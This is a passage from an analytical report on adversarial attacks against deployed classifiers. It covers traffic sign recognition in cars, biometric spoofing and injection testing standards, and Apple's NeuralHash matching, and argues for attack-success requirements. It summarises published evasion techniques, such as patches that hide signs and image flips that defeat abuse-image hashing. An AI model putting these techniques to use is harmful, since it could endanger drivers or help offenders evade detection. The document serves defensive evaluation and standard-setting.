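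The recent evidence therefore supports the older finding that attackers prefer simple methods. None of these reports describes a criminal who calculated gradients. But criminals can now buy tools that vary the wording of every message, which makes variety cheaper and weakens Konstantin Berlin's argument that building such a tool is the expensive part of an attack. Berlin also bet in 2022 that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

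That assumption holds up better because attacks have more in common than their wording. Abnormal AI could still recognise Athena StealthRoute's messages by the structure of their links and the servers behind them, even though the text and web addresses kept changing. A team writing a threat model for a mail filter today should assume that an attacker can reword a message with almost no effort, and should look for features that are harder to replace, such as shared servers.

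## Evidence from traffic sign recognition in cars on sale

Owners of spam filters can study attacks by real criminals, but the evidence for cars comes from researchers who put up altered road signs, drive past them and note what the dashboard shows. Most of these researchers use either a hiding attack, which stops the car from recognising a real sign, or an appearing attack, which makes it recognise a sign that isn't there.

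### Early tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They generated about 1,500 signs, displayed them on a television in front of a camera, and kept roughly 100 that fooled a classifier from nearly every angle. They printed some of these and drove past them on a test track at 30–70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap.

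That 40% applies to signs that had already passed a strict selection, so a typical altered sign would fool the car less often. Morgulis and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed no sign. That outcome would be a success in a hiding attack, so their figure is not comparable with later ones.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks that did not involve road signs. An image made a Tesla turn on its wipers, and stickers on the road misled its lane recognition. Tesla replied that no driver would encounter the first attack, because the image was on a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that drivers could override Autopilot at any time. It added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. The point about the television is fair, but overriding Autopilot only helps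 if the driver notices the mistake in time.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Tests on one car cannot show whether an attack works on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, therefore tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The paper does not identify the cars, under an agreement with their makers, but it names five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

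One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers used RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that put stickers on signs. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then used it on the cars without knowing the cars' software. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate.

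The researchers drove each car past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times per combination. No map could have contained these temporary signs, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or as the car passed a speed limit sign.

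In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, one car's stop-sign function failed in all three runs. The same car recognised stop signs under the other four attacks and speed limits under all six.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

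FTE had the best published results, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, yet it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the worst published results but worked every time in one combination. Published transfer rates are therefore a poor basis for rating how feasible an attack on a particular car is.

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Their versions did about as well as the originals on research models, or better, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the low success rate. But part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises because the original papers mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas the car tests counted whole approaches.

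Three runs are also very few. If an attack fails in all three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. They add that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

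They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, in every run. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically retains it for at most three seconds, so the researchers inferred that these cars store a sign and its location until they have passed it.

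The memory makes hiding attacks harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car to display the sign. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose that a car has ten such moments and that they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

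0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Assuming independence is a simplification, because the car sees the same sign in much the same light from one moment to the next. If an attack instead worked either at all ten moments or at none, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real attacks probably fall between these two extremes.

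Wang and colleagues express the same idea in two measures, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing. They divide the distance d over which the car can detect a sign into n equal segments. In segment i, the attack works on a share hᵢ of frames if it hides a sign, or aᵢ if it makes one appear. If v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign, then

SysHA = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^k

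SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)]^k

where k = d/(nvt), the number of memorising moments per segment. Multiplying the shares again treats the moments as independent.

For example, suppose d is 30 metres, v is 10 metres per second, t is one second and there are three segments, so k = 1. A hiding attack that works on 90%, 90% and 20% of frames in the three segments has an average success rate of 67%. But SysHA is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 16%, because the car will probably detect the sign in the last segment. For an appearing attack with the same success rates, SysAA is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 99%.

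The researchers recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks on research models that the attacker knew in full. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second, because they did not know exactly how quickly the cars memorise a sign:

| Attack | Average share of frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The appearing version of SIB worked on about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its system-level success rate (SysAA) was 87.6%, almost double the hiding version's rate (SysHA).

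Memory does not fully explain the results on the cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks, while the car whose stop-sign function failed has it. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor and leave the other causes to future work. The study also does not show that makers added memory for security. Memory is useful in everyday driving, since a driver needs to know about a stop sign until reaching it and about a speed limit after passing the sign.

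The slow test speed probably also helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If a hiding attack worked on 90% of frames throughout and the car needed one second to memorise a sign, SysHA would be about 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. A low attack success rate on a car park roof is therefore weak evidence of safety at normal speeds.

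### Stronger attacks since then

Hiding attacks on speed limit signs have since worked on cars on sale. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) used patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The patches match the sign's colour by day, but at night they shine in the car's headlights and change how the sign looks to the camera. In a survey of 50 people, the altered signs looked almost as natural as ordinary ones.

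The researchers drove each of two 2024 car models towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times without patches and 20 times with them. With patches, the Toyota Yaris recognised the sign in 40% of runs, down from 95%, and the Nissan e-Note in 25%, down from 90%. In one case the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and in another the e-Note displayed 60 km/h.

With 20 runs, these percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance. The signs, the light and the attack all differed from those in the earlier study, so the drop doesn't show that these cars are weaker than the four tested there. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute their success to the steady effect of the patches, which reflect headlights back from almost any angle. The cars approached from 50 metres away at 5 km/h, which took about 36 seconds, and the patches could have failed at any point in that time.

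They also propose a defence that puts polarising filters on the headlights and the camera. In tests on research models, it stopped every attack on stop signs, but a quarter of the attacks on a 65 mph sign still fooled one of the two models. They did not test it against an adaptive attack.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes appearing attacks that use pictures made with an AI image generator. The pictures resemble street art or advertising, but detectors identify them as road signs. The researchers tested the pictures on two cars from leading brands, placing them in front of the car or to one side. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. Between runs, the researchers drove the car away and made sure its memory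 was clear.

This matches the arithmetic for cars that need to be fooled only once. However, Ma and colleagues did not compare cars with and without memory, and their pictures also fooled research models in most frames, so memory may have contributed little. They tested only two cars and two types of sign.

An attack can also mislead a model consistently enough to get past checks that look for flickering results. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shone an infrared torch through a printed film onto a sign, using equipment that cost less than $50. People cannot see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter can. In one video from a moving vehicle, the model gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer in 162 of 163 frames. They tested only openly available models, so it is uncertain whether the attack would fool a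 car on sale.

Car buyers can learn little from this research about their own cars. Wang and colleagues informed all four makers but did not reveal which car had failed. Ma and colleagues also reported the weakness without naming the brands. Zimmer and colleagues notified Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, and set up a web page to track the replies.

### Separate limits for hidden and false signs

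A requirement for sign recognition should limit how often attacks cause the function the driver relies on to fail, measured over the car's whole approach to a sign. A limit on the share of frames in which an attack succeeds could pass a car that misses the sign or fail one that displays it correctly. The requirement also needs separate limits for hiding and appearing attacks, because a design that helps against one can make the other easier.

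Suppose a carmaker reduces false signs by having the car remember a sign only after three detections. In the example with ten independent moments, the appearing attack's success rate would fall from 65% to 7%. But the hiding attack's success rate would rise from 35% to 93%, because the car would now need to detect the real sign three times. The average of the two rates would stay at 50%, so a single limit on that average would not reflect the change.

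The maker could write the two limits like this:

- **Hiding.** With stickers or patches on up to 10% of a stop sign's surface, the car fails to display the sign in time on at most 5% of approaches.
- **Appearing.** With a printed picture of up to one square metre beside the road, the car displays a sign that isn't there on at most 1% of approaches.

Both should specify speeds of 25 to 35 mph, in daylight and at night with headlights on. Tests in daylight alone would have missed the retroreflective patches.

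When the maker divides the requirement among components, the two limits lead to very different targets for the recognition software. Suppose that the car remembers a sign after one detection, checks for signs at ten independent moments during each approach, and may fail on 1% of approaches under either attack. The software could then miss a real sign at up to 63% of moments, because 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%, but could report a false one at only 0.1% of them. The 63% is too lenient in practice, since an attack that works at one moment will often work at the next. The maker would have to measure how strongly the results at different moments are correlated, or test the whole car.

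The acceptable rates also depend on what the car does with the sign. If the car only displays the speed limit, an attentive driver can ignore a 5 km/h reading on a motorway. If it brakes automatically, the same mistake could cause a crash. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. A maker that adds automatic braking to an existing display function should therefore reconsider both acceptable rates, even if the camera and software stay the same.

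## Evidence from face recognition and image matching

Android's rules and several certification schemes set maximum success rates for attacks on face and fingerprint recognition and specify how laboratories should measure them, so manufacturers usually don't have to choose their own limits. Carmakers, by contrast, have to decide how often a camera may misread an altered sign.

The attacks take two forms. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on a tablet. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image or video straight to the software. Both are evasion attacks. To resist them, the system has to judge whether a face is real as well as whether it matches the owner's.

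### Limits on spoofing

Two error rates describe the ordinary accuracy of a biometric system. The false rejection rate is how often it rejects the right person, and the false acceptance rate is how often it accepts a randomly chosen stranger. As the Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out, neither accounts for an active attacker. A phone that accepts only one stranger in 50,000 might still unlock for any good photo of its owner. Google therefore added the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts using a copy of the owner's face, fingerprint or voice that succeed.

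The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives these limits for the three classes of biometric unlocking:

| Class | All spoofs | Simple spoofs | Harder spoofs | Any one type | What the biometric may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% | Confirm the owner's identity to apps, with a PIN or password at least every 72 hours |
| 2 (weak) | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Confirm identity to apps but not release their secret keys, with a PIN or password at least every 24 hours |
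| 1 (convenience) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | Unlock the phone but not serve apps, with a PIN or password at least every 24 hours |

All three classes also limit false rejections to 10%, as the mail gateway's requirement does with its false-alarm ceiling. They link the acceptable spoofing rate to the possible harm by restricting what a phone can do with the result if it is easier to spoof.

Some specialists thought the top class was too lenient and wanted a limit closer to 1%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*.

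### How testers choose and count attacks

Much of this testing follows ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that covers methods for testing spoof detection, rules for reporting the results and a classification of known attacks (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisations that use the standard set the pass marks.

Android's testers first look for the most effective version of each spoof. For a face, they might bend a printed photo at the cheeks, cut out the eyes, change the lighting or smudge the lens. They also move the spoof around the phone in steps of 10 degrees and note where it works. After that, they measure how often the spoof succeeds, with at least ten people and ten attempts per person. They must also show that the spoof would succeed if spoof detection were switched off, since a poor photo would make any phone look secure.

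The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, chooses attacks by the effort they take. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has three levels, which for faces look like this:

| Level | Attacker | Time | Examples | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Layman | Under a day | Printed photo, photo on a phone, simple deepfake made from one photo | Yes |
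| B | Proficient | Under a week | Paper mask, video, simple deepfake made from several images | Yes |
| C | Expert | Over a week | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake | No |

Time, expertise and equipment also appear in the feasibility ratings for vehicles. FIDO leaves out knowledge of the product and access to it, because anyone can buy a copy to practise on.

The laboratory picks six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B, and must tailor four of the eight to the product's technology. FIDO's staff approve the selection so that different laboratories set tests of similar difficulty. The laboratory then makes each spoof for 15 people and tries it ten times, for a total of

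14 × 15 × 10 = 2,100 attempts.

FIDO certifies both biometric components, such as a phone's fingerprint reader, and services that compare a selfie with an identity document. Commercial laboratories also offer tests of their own. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes one with a stricter limit but fewer people:

| Test | People | Types of attack | Attempts | Highest permitted success rate |
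|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO component, lower level | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 15% for each type |
| FIDO component, higher level | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 7% for each type |
| FIDO selfie check | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 7% for each type and 4% overall |
| iBeta Level 2, whole system | 6 | 5 | 300 | 1% |

The tests also differ in what they cover, which a buyer who compared only the percentages would miss. iBeta's Level 2 typically includes silicone masks, which FIDO leaves out, but it limits materials to $300 for each type of attack.

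A 7% limit allows ten successes in the 150 attempts with each type of attack. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. They probably aren't independent, because a mask that works once on a person's account is likely to work again. All ten successes could involve the same person, so a product could pass even if one of the 15 people had no protection against that attack. FIDO notes that makers are likely to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

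The limit also applies to each attempt, not to the attacker's whole budget. FIDO lets users of selfie checks try up to five times. If an attack worked 7% of the time and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%.

### What certified products can miss

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, an independent evaluation for NIST, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested software that looks for signs of spoofing in face images without using special sensors. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that they tested 82 programs and that combining several improved detection. It concludes that the best programs should give businesses confidence that they are catching most spoofs.

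Silicone masks were much harder to detect. According to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, only three programs kept false rejections under 5% in that test, and a product that rejects more genuine users than that is impractical. FIDO chose not to test such masks, which leaves a gap, though products with depth sensors might do better than the software NIST tested.

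ID Tech's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program* explains that NIST used nine types of attack and did not fully disclose what they were. FIDO's laboratories, by contrast, must give a product's maker their spoof recipes and materials well before the test. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the maker could tune its product to those spoofs.

Android's tests mainly cover copies of the owner's face or fingerprint. They leave out attacks that use LEDs or special patterns, although the Android Open Source Project considers it plausible that research will show such attacks to be effective. The tests would therefore not cover an attacker who calculated a pattern to fool the model, as researchers do with road signs, and a certificate for resisting photos and masks is little evidence that the model would resist that attacker.

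### Standards for injection attacks in 2026

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. Android requires biometric sensors in its two higher security classes to keep false data out even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. That is much harder to guarantee when a bank asks a new customer for a selfie over the internet, because the attacker may own the phone or computer that sends it.

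One defence is to require a response the attacker could not have prepared. For example, the service can shine coloured lights on the user's face in a random order or ask the user to say an unexpected phrase. In January 2025, the FIDO Alliance required makers of selfie checks to document their protection against injection, but the laboratory only had to check the documents. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reported in February 2026 that FIDO had since added requirements on detecting injection.

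Europe has a provisional specification for testing injection attack detection, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), with an initial life of three years and a review after two. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. iBeta has started testing products against the European specification, and some products have passed it at other laboratories.

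Progress is slower partly because two professions have to agree on what to measure. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that biometric testers measure error rates, whereas IT security testers check whether they can get in. Both approaches make sense here, because a fake video may fool the software only some of the time, while a method of replacing the camera's output may work every time once somebody has found it. In the second case, a success rate of 1% would describe the risk poorly.

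### Apple's plan to match photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of known child abuse images. About a week later, before launching the system, it published a threat model. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) describes the document as an attempt to address concerns about surveillance, so it is unclear how much of the analysis Apple did before it designed the system.

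Apple (2021) describes five steps:

1. The phone computes a NeuralHash for each photo. This is a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the photo.
2. The phone compares the code with an encrypted database, without learning whether it matches.
3. Apple's servers can read the matches only after an account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 photos.
4. A second, independent matching method checks low-resolution copies of those photos. Its purpose is to reject harmless photos that somebody has altered to cause a match.
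5. Human reviewers examine the remaining copies before Apple disables the account and reports it.

Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At that assumed rate, an account with five million photos would have five false matches on average. If these were independent, the chance of at least 30 would be about three in 100 trillion.

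This figure, like a phone's false acceptance rate, covers accidental matches but not attacks. An attacker who can make harmless photos match could send someone 40 of them. Apple included the fourth and fifth steps because it recognised this risk.

### What researchers found about NeuralHash

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a photo into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. Ninety-six planes divide this space, and each adds a 0 or a 1 to the photo's hash, depending on which side of the plane the point is on.

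To change the code, an attacker only has to push the point across one plane. To produce a particular code, the attacker has to get it on the right side of all 96. The researchers tried both on 10,000 photos, using dog pictures in place of the abuse database:

| Attack | Success rate | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Match the code of a chosen dog picture | 90.81% | 1,190 steps |
| Change the code, altering any part of the photo | 100% | 5 steps |
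| Change the code, altering only edges | 99.95% | 150 steps |
| Change the code, altering as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 21.5 pixels changed |

Changing one of the 96 digits would be enough only if the system required an exact match. But the researchers could also change more than half the digits in every photo with alterations that were still hard to see.

Ordinary editing also worked. Flipping a photo from left to right changed 29% of the digits on average, and rotating it by one degree changed over 5%. Anyone can flip a photo with a basic image editor and flip it back later, so an offender would need neither the model nor technical skill.

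Apple had anticipated the first attack in the table. The 90.81% success rate is against NeuralHash alone, whereas a false accusation would also require the altered photos to get past the second matching method and the reviewers. Struppek and colleagues recommended a second check on the server that attackers could not inspect, which Apple had already described, but objected that it would require Apple to be able to read the photos. Apple addressed this by giving its servers only low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and only above the threshold. Struppek and colleagues did not test the second method, so their results do not show how often an attack on the whole system would succeed.

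Apple's threat model is much weaker on people who alter abuse images to avoid a match. It mentions resizing, cropping and format changes, but does not discuss deliberate evasion. None of its seven security and privacy requirements states what share of known images the system should catch. In terms of the requirement template, Apple set a very strict limit on false alarms but no limit on the attack success rate. The system might still have caught offenders who did not try to hide, but the threat model gives no way to judge how well it would catch those who did.

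### The privacy objections and the end of the plan

Many critics were more worried about what else the system could search for. A government might, for example, press Apple to add political images to the database. Apple's threat model covered this risk. Apple accepted only images submitted by at least two child safety organisations under different governments, and it promised to refuse requests to add anything else.

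This objection does not depend on technical weaknesses, since a system that nobody could evade would be even more useful for surveillance. Easy evasion, in turn, would make the system less effective against abuse even if everyone trusted Apple. Forced matches are relevant to both the technical and the privacy debates, because a government could spread altered images among its opponents to get them flagged. Struppek and colleagues opposed the system on both grounds.

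Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it. Its public explanations were mostly about privacy and security in general, so the decision is not good evidence that Apple considered NeuralHash too easy to fool.

### Why biometrics has numerical limits

Numerical limits were practical in biometrics because the task is well defined and anyone can tell whether an attack succeeded, since a phone either opens for a photo or stays locked. The attacks are also countable, because someone has to make each mask or print each photo. A laboratory can therefore group the methods by cost and skill and test 14 of them. An attacker can edit a malicious file in far more ways, and many of the edits cost almost nothing.

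A common test lets buyers compare products, at least roughly, but it is just as important that someone demands the result. Phone makers must meet Google's rules for their phones to count as compatible with Android. FIDO started certifying biometric components partly to spare business customers from doing their own checks, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*. Apple designed its matching system, set its limits and would have run it, and no customer or outside body required a test against deliberate evasion.

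Traffic sign recognition seems better suited to this approach than malware detection. A tester can see whether the right sign appears on the dashboard, and could group attacks that use stickers, projectors or printed pictures by the effort they take. But there is no agreed test, and no regulator or buyer requires systems to pass one.
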